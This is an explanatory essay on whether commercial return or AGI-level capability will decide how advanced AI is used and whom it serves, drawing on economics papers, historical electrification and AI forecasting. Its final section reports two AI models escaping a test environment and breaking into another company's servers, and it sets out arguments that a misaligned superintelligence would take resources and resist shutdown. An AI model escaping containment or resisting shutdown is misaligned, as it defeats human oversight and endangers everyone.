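# Whether profit or AGI-level capability will decide how advanced AI is used and whom it serves

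## The question and the ideas it rests on

Private companies develop most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A small group of them, the frontier developers, train the most capable models, and a handful of very large technology firms pay for most of the data centres. People who study AI disagree about what will decide how these systems affect everyone else. Some point to profit, and others to capability, or what the systems can do, especially whether they come to match or exceed people at nearly all mental work.

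The commercial argument is that training and running the best models costs enormous sums, and the people who fund this work want a profit. Developers therefore direct their models, staff and computing time towards customers who will pay, and neglect uses that would mostly help people with little money. On this view, better models enlarge the market but do little to change whom it serves.

According to the capability argument, a company responds to market incentives because it needs workers, customers and lenders. An AI system that could do research, run firms and design its own successors might give its controller most of what those people used to provide. Prices would then explain little about how the system was used or whom it served. That would depend on whether anyone could control it, and on who that was.

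Suppose a developer has a model that can design drugs, and must choose between a treatment for baldness and one for drug-resistant tuberculosis, which mostly affects people in poor countries. If profit decides, the developer will choose the baldness drug. Now suppose a later system can do all the laboratory reasoning for either drug in an afternoon, for the price of the electricity. If tuberculosis still goes without a cure, the lack of a paying market no longer explains much. Who gives the system its instructions, and whether it follows them, now matters more, since the same system could presumably design a new disease. Someone who thinks profit decides would reply that trials in patients still cost money, and somebody has to be willing to pay for them.

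Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: what developers build, what people use it for, and who gains. Profit could decide one without deciding the others. A developer might train a model to sell to banks, and a charity might then use it on tuberculosis. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) explains that this is possible because an AI model costs a lot to develop but little to copy, so its owner can often extend it to millions more users at little extra cost. The question of use involves both deployment and diffusion. Deployment is putting a trained model to work, whether by selling it, giving it away or using it inside the company. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday work after its invention, and it can take far longer.

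Who gains from AI is a separate question from how it is used, because those who create value do not always keep it. Economists often track one part of this through the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work rather than going to owners of capital. That share could fall even in a country that used AI everywhere and for good purposes.

### Return, externality and surplus

Return on investment is what a project earns compared with what it costs. If the baldness drug costs $100 million and brings in $120 million, the return is 20%. If the tuberculosis drug costs the same and brings in $30 million, its backers lose 70% of their money, however many lives it saves. Investors in AI have begun to press companies on returns. In *Big Tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, Morales quotes the fund manager Dec Mullarkey as saying, "For investors it's no longer growth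 at any cost". Some AI developers have become public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to ease this pressure. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter its price. A patient cured of tuberculosis stops infecting the neighbours, who pay nothing for that benefit. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the damage although it bought nothing from the developer. A company that looks only at its return will do too little of what benefits outsiders and too much of what hurts them.

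Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $500 for a course of pills and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $480. A company can therefore seek profit and still leave most of the benefit with its users, which weakens the simplest version of the commercial argument. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that the price of an abundant digital good may fall towards zero while its benefit stays immense, and that a scarce or monopolised input may fetch a high price while making people worse off. But because consumer surplus measures benefit by what people would pay, a patient who has only $5 can never have a surplus above $5, even if the pills save that patient's life.

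### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes one route from AGI to superintelligence called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Whether people could control the resulting AI depends largely on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

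Definitions of AGI vary in ways that matter to this question, and some are based on mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) lists the mental skills of a well-educated adult and proposes tasks to test each one. It aims to define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and says it does not directly predict automation. O'Neill and colleagues report that, on this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with strong results in mathematics and poor ones in long-term memory.

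Other definitions are based on economic results. OpenAI built its founding definition of AGI around "economically valuable" work, though its account of AGI has changed over the years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify. According to leaked documents discussed in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Microsoft and OpenAI also set a stricter financial test, tying the term to $100 billion in profits.

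A model can count as AGI by its abilities but not by its economic effect, or the reverse. It might match an educated adult on every test of ability and still replace few workers, because it makes one ruinous mistake in a thousand tasks or because the law requires a human signature. Another model might pass the profit test by writing superb software that earns a company $100 billion, yet fail the test of abilities because it remembers nothing from one day to the next.

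*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines a real dispute over whether current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing and how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve little weight today. The disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things.

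The definition of AGI can also settle the larger argument unnoticed. If AGI means a system that has earned $100 billion, nobody can build it without commercial success, which leaves no room to ask whether capability could advance faster than profit. A definition by ability is preferable here because it keeps that question open.

### Three readings of the common good

The common good is the benefit of everyone affected. One can judge it by total welfare, by how fairly people share the gains, or by the state of the institutions they all depend on.

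The total-welfare reading adds up everyone's gains and subtracts everyone's losses. The fair-distribution reading asks who receives them. The philosopher John Rawls's well-known difference principle, for example, accepts inequalities only if they make the least advantaged group as well off as possible. The shared-institutions reading is closest to the traditional meaning of "the common good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* describes facilities, such as courts, public schools and clean air, that members of a community owe one another because of interests they have in common. Santa Clara University's *The Common Good* similarly refers to the social systems, institutions and environments "on which we all depend".

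The readings can give different answers, as in an invented town of 100 people where ten own the local firms and ninety work in them. The firms adopt AI, profits rise and wages fall slightly.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with a tax on owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 10 owners | $100,000 | $150,000 | $136,500 |
| Each of 90 workers | $40,000 | $39,000 | $40,500 |
| Whole town | $4.60 million | $5.01 million | $5.01 million |

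The town as a whole gains $410,000. A dollar usually matters more to a poorer person, so total income can mislead about total welfare, but the result survives a standard correction. If each person's welfare rises with the logarithm of income, the owners' gains come to 10 × ln(150/100), or about 4.1 units, and the workers' losses to 90 × ln(40/39), or about 2.3. Total welfare goes up. Yet ninety people out of a hundred are worse off, and the last column proves that nobody needed to be. The untaxed outcome passes on total welfare and fails on distribution. (The example assumes that the tax does not discourage the owners from investing, which a critic would certainly dispute.)

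None of these figures measures the town's institutions. Suppose the owners' firms also run the only newspaper and the software the court uses to rank cases. Every resident could have a higher income and still depend on a press and a court that answer to ten people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "private society", whose members care only about their own affairs. Even if salaries and surveillance get people to fill every public role properly, some philosophers think something is missing, because nobody cares about the shared facilities. One of their reasons is practical, since sooner or later doing the right thing will go against people's own interests. An AI company that serves public hospitals well for as long as the contract is profitable raises the same worry.

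### Short run and long run

The commercial and capability arguments could both be true, because the first is mainly about the short run, when AI developers still need investors, customers and human staff, and the second is mainly about the long run, after AGI.

Some of the most prominent opponents in the debate accept a version of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the five agree that AI will behave like an ordinary technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Before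 strong AGI, they expect that people whose tasks AI takes over can mostly move to other tasks, and that industries will hand work over slowly. They also agree that strong AGI, if it arrived within a decade, would not be ordinary at all.

The same split helps explain why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much. O'Neill and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to assume AGI while most economists do not, and that the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. An economist who predicts a few per cent of extra output over ten years and a researcher who predicts explosive growth may be forecasting the effects of different technologies.

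By December 2026 AI had advanced far beyond GPT-4. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the developer Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. He found it with the company's model, Claude, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts certified it within a day using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Spending is also very large. Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending on leases, buildings, equipment and energy, though part of that is unrelated to data centres. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than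 you think* (2026) covers a separate Morgan Stanley analysis, which found roughly $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on the balance sheets of seven firms. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

That leaves two disputes. The first is when, if ever, capability will replace profit in deciding how advanced AI is used. In 2025 the five essayists expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Riemann proof already casts doubt on that forecast, although Alpöge chose the approach before Claude went beyond the mathematics he had mastered. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a computer can check a proof line by line, but no such check exists for running a hospital ward. They hold that strong AGI will need long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think that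 automated AI research will overcome such obstacles quickly.

The other dispute is whether early commercial choices fix the later outcome. O'Neill and colleagues believe they do, because an economy that aims at endless growth would end up training AGI to pursue growth as well. This conjecture would be wrong if AGI were successfully aligned to some other aim. A more modest version of the argument does not depend on it. Some of the technology companies' leases run for 30 years, well beyond when many forecasters expect AGI. Whoever holds the data centres, models and debts when AGI arrives will have acquired them under ordinary commercial pressure, and may be the one giving AGI its instructions.

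## The case that commercial return decides what AI is used for

A frontier developer spends most of its money on chips, data centres and researchers before it has a model to sell. Hardly any company can cover this from earnings, and shareholders and lenders supply the rest. They could invest in property or government bonds instead, so they expect AI to pay at least as well. The developer must therefore find customers, and what a customer pays depends on how much money they have as well as how much the product helps them. O'Neill and colleagues argue that markets in general allocate resources by ability to pay. They add that markets respond more to what people want than to what they need, and that advertising influences those wants.

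Commercial pressure shapes how AI is used even if nobody involved is greedy. A researcher who would rather work on tuberculosis still needs computing time, and the manager who allocates it has to show investors some revenue. A developer that ignored returns for long would struggle to raise money and would soon have to stop training frontier models. A founder with voting control or a rich parent company can resist this pressure for years, but someone still has to fund the work.

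Investors act on the return they expect, which may never arrive. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, cited a 2025 study in which 95% of the enterprises investing in AI were getting no return (*Not All Is Well with AI*, World Bank talk, 2026). Investment continued anyway. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), he blames the hurry on venture capitalists and other investors who think AGI is close. If he is right, these investors are still seeking a return, but their decisions rest partly on a belief about capability, and they will get that return only if the technology does what they hope.

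### A worked example

Suppose a developer could spend $500 million adapting a model into either a tax adviser for 10 million professionals or a crop disease adviser for 100 million smallholders. Either would leave each user $150 better off, but the professionals can pay $100 each and the smallholders only $3.

| | Use A | Use B | Use B at a lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
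| Total benefit | $1.5 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Revenue | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Cost | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Profit | $0.5 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

The developer builds A and drops B, although B would do ten times as much good. Ordinary market figures would not reveal the mistake, because they value B at what people would pay for it, which is at most $0.3 billion. B's $15 billion benefit appears only if someone counts the harvests.

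If a better model can do most of the engineering, B's cost falls to $100 million. B then earns $0.2 billion, so the developer builds it. Capability has changed the result, but the developer is still applying the same rule.

Breaking even may not be enough, however. If B cost $250 million, it would return 20%, while A returns 100%, so a developer with computing time for only one would still pick A. B would have to cost less than $150 million to have the higher return.

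Credit or reuse of A's model could make B viable. If the $150 comes as extra crop income, smallholders could borrow against the harvest and pay far more than $3, provided that someone was willing to make 100 million tiny loans. If the model behind A already covers crop disease, the developer might sell almost the same product to professionals for $100 and to smallholders for $3, as drug companies sometimes charge different prices in rich and poor countries. Someone would still have to spend part of the $500 million on testing the advice in local fields and languages.

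### Why replacing workers pays

Return also influences which technologies people invent, an idea economists call directed innovation. Acemoglu developed much of the theory, and he and the economist Pascual Restrepo have applied it to automation. They treat work as a collection of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which always reduces the labour share. They call this the displacement effect. Other inventions create new tasks that people do best, as when growing industries began to need clerks while machinery displaced farm labourers in the nineteenth century. This reinstatement effect always raises the labour share.

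*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses data on US industries to attribute three decades of slower job growth to faster displacement of workers by automation, weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks, and slow productivity growth. It infers the first two from changes in each industry's figures, so the result depends on its model being right.

Automation can help workers overall if it makes production much cheaper, because people then have more to spend on other things, which other workers make. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about "brilliant" machines than about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace a person but save very little. Suppose a call centre handles 2 million calls a year at $5 each, a bill of $10 million that is nearly all wages. Software that does the job for $4.80 a call replaces the staff but saves only $0.4 million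 a year. At 50 cents a call, the staff lose just as much but the saving is $9 million, and spending that money creates work elsewhere.

Tax is part of the reason a company might automate work that a person could do for less. In an article for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that governments tax labour while giving companies tax breaks, fast write-offs and interest deductions on equipment. As an invented example, suppose a person does a job for $100 and software does it for $105. If taxes add $20 to the cost of the person and $2 to the cost of the software, the employer saves $13 by buying the software, even though it costs $5 more before tax. Acemoglu repeated the complaint at the World Bank, where he said that lopsided subsidies to capital discourage companies from training workers.

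In his World Bank talk, he also blamed business models. The large technology firms make much of their money by selling software to big companies, which will readily pay for tools that cut the wage bill. Building a tool that helps an electrician diagnose a fault takes knowledge of the trade, which the technology firms mostly lack, and good data, for which there is hardly a market. Start-ups might do better, but many plan from the outset to sell themselves to a large firm. Each improvement in automation also makes further investment in it more attractive than investment in a rival approach.

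He also argues that since Alan Turing's time, researchers in the field have dreamed of machines that outdo people, and so undervalue tools that assist them. If engineers automate partly because they admire automation, profit explains less than the rest of his argument suggests.

The theory of so-so technologies also predicts, awkwardly, that workers should do better as AI improves, because more of it becomes brilliant. In the World Bank talk, Acemoglu put the cost saving from early generative AI at about 14% across a range of tasks and said it was probably larger by then. He expects people to keep an advantage in new tasks because he thinks machines have no natural filter to separate their creative ideas from their bad ones. In mathematics, a computer can supply that filter by checking each step of a proof, though he may still be right where no such check exists. But an AI that could also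 do the new tasks would remove the reinstatement effect, which is the main source of hope in his theory.

The economist Noah Smith doubts that anyone can steer innovation away from automation. In Noahpinion's *Book review* he criticises *Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and another MIT economist, Simon Johnson. Seabright (2024), an economist in Toulouse, summarises the book as claiming that what matters is the social and institutional context in which people adopt a technology. Smith objects that the book imagines a "menu of technologies" from which society could choose, but gives no example of a government or union getting a company to choose a different invention for the workers' benefit. He also thinks nobody can tell in advance which inventions will replace labour. Some leading experts thought AI would soon replace radiologists, but demand for radiologists boomed.

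Smith's evidence on robots is stronger than his anecdotes. Acemoglu and Restrepo had linked industrial robots to lower employment and wages in the US, but Smith lists studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and Finland in which adopting robots or other advanced machines was associated with more jobs. Several of these studies look at individual companies, which may have grown by taking customers from rivals that then shrank, so they don't show what happened to employment overall. Acemoglu treats the early Industrial Revolution as a time when machines enriched owners while wages stagnated. Smith cites estimates that real wages rose about 12% between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose about 16%, which would mean that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did.

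He adds that wages rose sharply in China when its garment workers used later versions of the same looms. That example supports Acemoglu's argument as much as it weakens it, because it means the machine alone did not determine who gained.

Smith's criticism is mostly about steering and doesn't dispute the role of profit. He assumes by default that the people who commercialised the telegraph and the power loom had much the same motives. If so, commercial return determines which inventions are pursued, and whether workers gain is partly luck. This overstates the role of luck for some products, since a company selling call-centre software knows whose wages its customers hope to save.

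### The AI layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a mathematical model to explain why companies might keep replacing workers with AI after the layoffs start to hurt their own sales, even if every company foresaw the damage.

In the model, N identical firms each decide what share of their jobs to hand to AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm the wage, w, minus the cost of the AI, c, but it also reduces the industry's sales because the worker has less to spend. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's goods, and a new job or a benefit replaces a share η of the income they lose. Each layoff therefore costs the industry λ(1 − η)w in sales. The firms share that loss equally, so the firm that made the layoff bears only 1/N of it.

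In the paper's illustrative example, scaled to a wage of $100, AI costs $30, so each replacement saves $70. A replaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage and spends half of all income on the industry's goods, so sales fall by $35. Fitting AI into the work also costs money, and that cost rises by $1 per job for each additional 1% of jobs a firm automates.

With seven firms, each one loses only $5 of its own sales per layoff, so it keeps automating until the fitting cost reaches $65, at 65% of jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and stop at 35% of jobs. The table shows the results for every 100 jobs, which paid $10,000 in wages before AI.

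| | Jobs automated | Change in owners' profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | $0 | $10,000 |
| Seven firms deciding together | 35% | +$612.50 | $7,550 |
| Seven firms deciding separately | 65% | +$162.50 | $5,450 |
| Very many firms deciding separately | 70% | $0 | $5,100 |

In the last row, the firms have cut labour costs enormously, but lost sales and fitting costs offset the entire saving. In general, if N is the number of firms, s the saving per job, ℓ the lost sales per job and k the rate at which fitting costs climb, firms that decide separately automate a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of jobs, compared with (s − ℓ)/k if they decide together. The gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with N.

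Firms automate too much even when they foresee the lost sales. A firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it gives up its own savings, so automating is its best choice whatever the others do. The problem is worse with a so-so technology. If the AI cost $80 and took no effort to integrate, each replacement would save $20 but lose the industry $35 in sales. All seven firms would still replace everyone, because each would bear only $5 of that loss, and their owners would together end up $15 worse off for every job replaced.

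Acemoglu and the two modellers disagree about competition. He thinks a less concentrated industry might have produced better tools for workers. In the layoff trap, more competition means more excess automation, and a monopolist would avoid the problem because it would bear the whole loss itself. Both could be right, since he is discussing which tools companies develop and they are discussing how far companies use a given tool.

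Better AI does not help either. If AI also produces more per job than a person, each firm automates even more to take customers from the others, and their gains cancel out. This part of the model matters most to the larger dispute because in it greater capability strengthens market pressure. Of the remedies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested, only a tax on automated jobs removed the problem completely.

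The result depends on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recovered all of it, the trap would vanish, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to past layoffs, after which workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports slightly more hopeful results from a simulated labour market. When AI became available at 70% of the human wage, firms dismissed about 22 workers per run, and 94% of them found work again at some point. But unemployment still rose by 4.1 percentage points, partly because AI filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. Even with dismissals banned, AI reduced employment by five people. Workers who find new jobs may also earn less than before, so the simulation doesn't show how much income they recover.

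Owners' spending matters as well, though less. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's goods. If they spent half their profits there, the same share as workers spend of their wages, the seven firms in the example would still automate about 61% of jobs, compared with 65% originally and the 35% they would choose together. Money that leaves one industry may also be spent in another, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the outcome would be worse in a model with many industries, since layoffs in one reduce sales in all of them. A critic could answer that spending on data centres, or a cut in interest rates, might make up for the lost demand. The model also leaves out buyers' gains from lower prices, even though its firms produce as much as before and sell it more cheaply.

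Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a weakness in the economy, not a crisis under way. Their proposed test is whether profits fall during mass layoffs. In standard models of competition, a technology that cuts costs should raise profits, so a fall would be hard to explain without something like the trap. They suggest looking first at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks.

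### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues ask how developers could align AI with human aims inside an economy that, in their view, does not itself pursue those aims. They call this the economic alignment problem. They argue that an economy driven by competition, profit and speed rewards companies for releasing models early, but not for safety, fairness or limiting energy use.

The diagnosis covers more than the choice of products. Efficiency may not save resources, because a company that learns to make something with less energy usually makes more of it. The people who label data and do other insecure work for AI are concentrated in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones capture the value. O'Neill and colleagues also examined 417 occupations and found that, on estimates from 2013, the jobs most open to automation tended to be less satisfying. On estimates from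 2023, that pattern had weakened or even reversed, and AI now threatens work that people find meaningful, such as teaching and therapy. The estimates measure which jobs AI could affect, and nobody yet knows which ones employers will automate. Still, an employer deciding whether to automate a job looks at the wage and gives little weight to whether anyone enjoys the work.

They also use climate change to argue that capability alone achieves little. They say the world already has the technology to stop burning fossil fuels, and renewable energy is cheaper, but vested interests and politics still stand in the way. The example is good evidence that inventing a solution doesn't guarantee its use. It is a weaker objection to profit, because the falling cost of solar power is the main reason companies now build so much of it, just as the developer builds Use B once its cost falls.

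A larger gap in the diagnosis is that O'Neill and colleagues do not compare AI built for profit with AI built some other way, though they do show that the incentives they describe exist. They believe that an economy organised around having enough would make the risks much smaller, but a government that built AI for military advantage rather than profit could also neglect safety and the poor.

### How much innovators keep

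In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators' profits above an ordinary return on capital amounted to only about 2.2% of the value that new technology created in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, because rivals copied the inventions and prices fell. This is evidence against the view that profit-seeking serves mainly the rich.

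In the example, the developer of Use A keeps half of the $1 billion of value created after costs, a much larger share than Nordhaus found. At Nordhaus's rate, a developer that made $0.5 billion would have created about $23 billion of value. If AI follows the historical pattern, nearly all of the benefit will go to the users of whatever companies choose to build.

Nordhaus's figure is much weaker evidence about what companies choose to build. His data cover only innovations that somebody made, so they leave out products like the dropped Use B. The benefits he measured also went to people roughly in proportion to what they bought, so people with little to spend gained little. His figure even gives the commercial argument some support, because if innovators keep such a small part of the value they create, their profits are a poor guide to which projects would do the most good.

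His average might not hold for AI, because it depends on rivals being able to copy an invention and undercut its owner. Copying a drug is easy once the patent runs out, but matching a frontier model currently takes a great deal of money and computing power. If only two or three companies could do it, they might keep much more than 2%.

The more practical reply is that prices are falling. Lower prices bring existing products to poorer customers, and lower development costs make new products like Use B worth building. But this helps only people who can pay something. If the smallholders could pay 50 cents each, B would bring in $50 million and would have to cost less than that to make a profit. If they could pay nothing, no cost reduction would make B profitable, and a charity or a government would have to fund it. Cheaper engineering also makes more products like A profitable, and these compete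 with B for the same staff and chips.

### Electricity on American farms

The United States at first left the spread of electricity, another general-purpose technology, largely to companies seeking a profit. Companies had been selling electric power in cities since the 1880s, but by 1930 only about 10% of farm homes had electricity, compared with about 85% of nonfarm homes, according to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*.

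The utilities had a commercial reason not to build rural lines. A mile of line in a town passed dozens of customers, while a mile in the country might pass three. Estimates of the cost of a rural line ran to about $2,000 a mile. If a utility borrowed that amount at 6% and repaid it over ten years, the line would cost about $272 a year before it carried any power. Three farms paying $36 a year each would bring in $108, too little to justify building it.

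In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made cheap, long-term loans, mostly to farmer-owned co-operatives. The co-operatives used simple standard designs and brought the cost of a line below $1,000 a mile. At $900 a mile, with a 3% loan over 25 years, the same line would cost about $52 a year, leaving part of the farmers' $108 for power and repairs. About a third of farm homes had electricity by 1940 and more than three-quarters by 1950. *Flip the Switch* (2015), by the economic historians Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, found that the loans raised crop output and productivity but had much smaller effects on the rest of the local economy.

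This is a real case of Use B. Utilities seeking a private return left millions of people unserved for decades, although the technology worked and would have helped them. These people were not necessarily too poor to pay. Farmers paid their bills once somebody lent on easier terms and found a cheaper way to build, so part of the obstacle was credit, and part was that the utilities had not tried very hard to cut costs.

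Private companies might also have electrified the remaining farms eventually. The share of farm homes with electricity had already risen from about 2% in 1920 to 10% in 1930, before the Depression slowed the expansion. Nobody can say how long the rest would have taken, but a family that got power in 1940 instead of 1955 avoided fifteen years of pumping water by hand.

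## The case that AGI-level capability will outweigh commercial return

Those who expect capability to outweigh profit think AGI will differ from electricity because it could do engineering, management and research itself, including the research that leads to better AI. Electricity could pump a farm's water, but people had to design cheaper power lines and run the co-operatives that built them, and somebody had to pay those people.

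The idea is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the machine that started it as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

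In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how quickly an intelligence explosion might happen, whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and why a machine's aims might differ from its makers'. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), longtime AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, tries to forecast when these events might happen.

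Their case combines four mechanisms. Any of them could operate without the others, and they have different consequences for the common good.

### One system for every use

In the earlier example, a developer had to choose between a tax adviser and a crop disease adviser because adapting a model to either job cost $500 million. A system that could do nearly all cognitive work would need no adapting. The developer would only have to decide whether to build it, and the abilities to fill in tax returns, diagnose blight and design tuberculosis drugs would arrive together.

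Current models already show this to some extent. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, too little to justify training a frontier model. Alpöge nevertheless got the proof with Claude, which Anthropic sells mostly for programming and office work. Early testers of Google's Gemini 4 Argon found a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world that exposed personal information, according to TRT Haber's *Google yeni yapay zeka modelini güvenlik endişeleriyle sınırlı erişime açtı*. Models gain harmful abilities in the same way, and Google says it designed Argon to refuse help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

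Generality can displace profit only if a system's skill carries over to work nobody trained it for and the system is cheap to run. The second condition is further from being met today. In Kantrowitz's interview *Sundar Pichai*, Alphabet's chief executive says that Google cannot meet all the demand for Argon, and that its cloud business is giving up short-term revenue so that the company can develop frontier models, though it may well expect larger sales later. Suppose an hour of scarce computing time can serve either one professional who pays $100 or ten smallholders who pay $3 each. The same system can do both jobs, but the professional gets the hour because that brings in more money.

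AGI-level capability would probably raise total welfare by producing useful things that no company would have paid to develop. There is much less reason to expect these benefits to be widely shared, since somebody would still have to ration the computing time.

### Research that speeds itself up

In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, the rate at which a system improves equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. Effort grows slowly while people do the research, but once AI does it, each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one.

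Suppose a developer takes 12 months to produce a new model. That model makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next improvement needs 1.2 times as much work because the easy ideas have gone. The next model then takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 9.6 months, and if this continues, each model takes 80% as long as the one before. Ten models arrive in about four and a half years instead of ten, and the tenth takes only seven weeks. If legislators began drafting a law when the fourth model appeared and passed it 18 months later, it would take effect after the ninth. A rival company that began work on a competing product at the same time and also needed 18 months would release it after the ninth model too.

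If each improvement needed 1.5 times as much work as the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and a new model would always take 12 months. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the problems get harder, and only if there are enough chips. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports that Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, saw shortages of memory and other components as a limit on how fast AI could accelerate, and thought this limit might be a good thing.

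A fast intelligence explosion would weaken shared institutions even if the system did exactly what its owner asked. Courts, regulators and voters would have little time to notice mistakes and correct them. The system would probably keep whatever aims and owner it started with.

### A lead that money cannot buy

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A company usually makes money from an invention by selling it, but a company with a system that could out-research and out-hack everyone else might gain more by keeping it. Even a very rich customer could not then buy the same advantage, because nobody would sell it.

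Mironov (2026), in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, imagines a button that summons AGI, with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of great prosperity. An ordinary person and the chief executive of the company that builds AGI face the same risk of death. The ordinary person stands to gain some prosperity, while the executive might rule the world, and so has much more reason to press the button. Anyone who expects a rival to press it would rather press it first. These people are responding to incentives, but a company's expected profits are only a small part of what they stand to gain.

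A lead matters this much only if it lasts and gives its holder power over things outside a computer, such as factories and armies. Leads have recently been short. In August 2026 the analysts at SemiAnalysis dismissed Gemini and stopped counting Google DeepMind among the frontier laboratories, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, but by November the Gemini 4 models had returned it to that group. Theft could also shorten a lead. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Governments can intervene too, as Washington did in June when it forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models.

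These examples come from a period when people set the pace of research. If AI doubled one company's pace but not its rivals', that company's lead would grow by a year's worth of ordinary progress every year.

A generous holder of AGI might raise total welfare and distribute it well. But courts and elections would no longer be strong enough to remove that holder or resist a worse successor.

### Systems that nobody controls

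Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its aims into it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting aims will only resemble the intended ones. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, though people now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost none. In their view, a superintelligence whose aims were off in a similar way would take the land, energy and materials that people need and stop anyone from switching it off. Everyone would die as a side effect, including the shareholders of the company that built it.

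If they are right, the outcome serves nobody's interests. Profit or rivalry might explain why a company built the system, but not what the system did afterwards. All three readings of the common good would also lead to the same judgment of that outcome.

The argument depends on training going wrong in ways that developers fail to catch, on the resulting system being strong enough to win the conflict that follows, and on someone building it despite the warnings. Mironov's racing argument makes the last condition plausible. There is evidence that control is already imperfect. TRT Haber reports that in July two of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, got out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers on their plans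 for preventing catastrophe, and none got more than a D+. The institute campaigns on these dangers, so it probably grades strictly.

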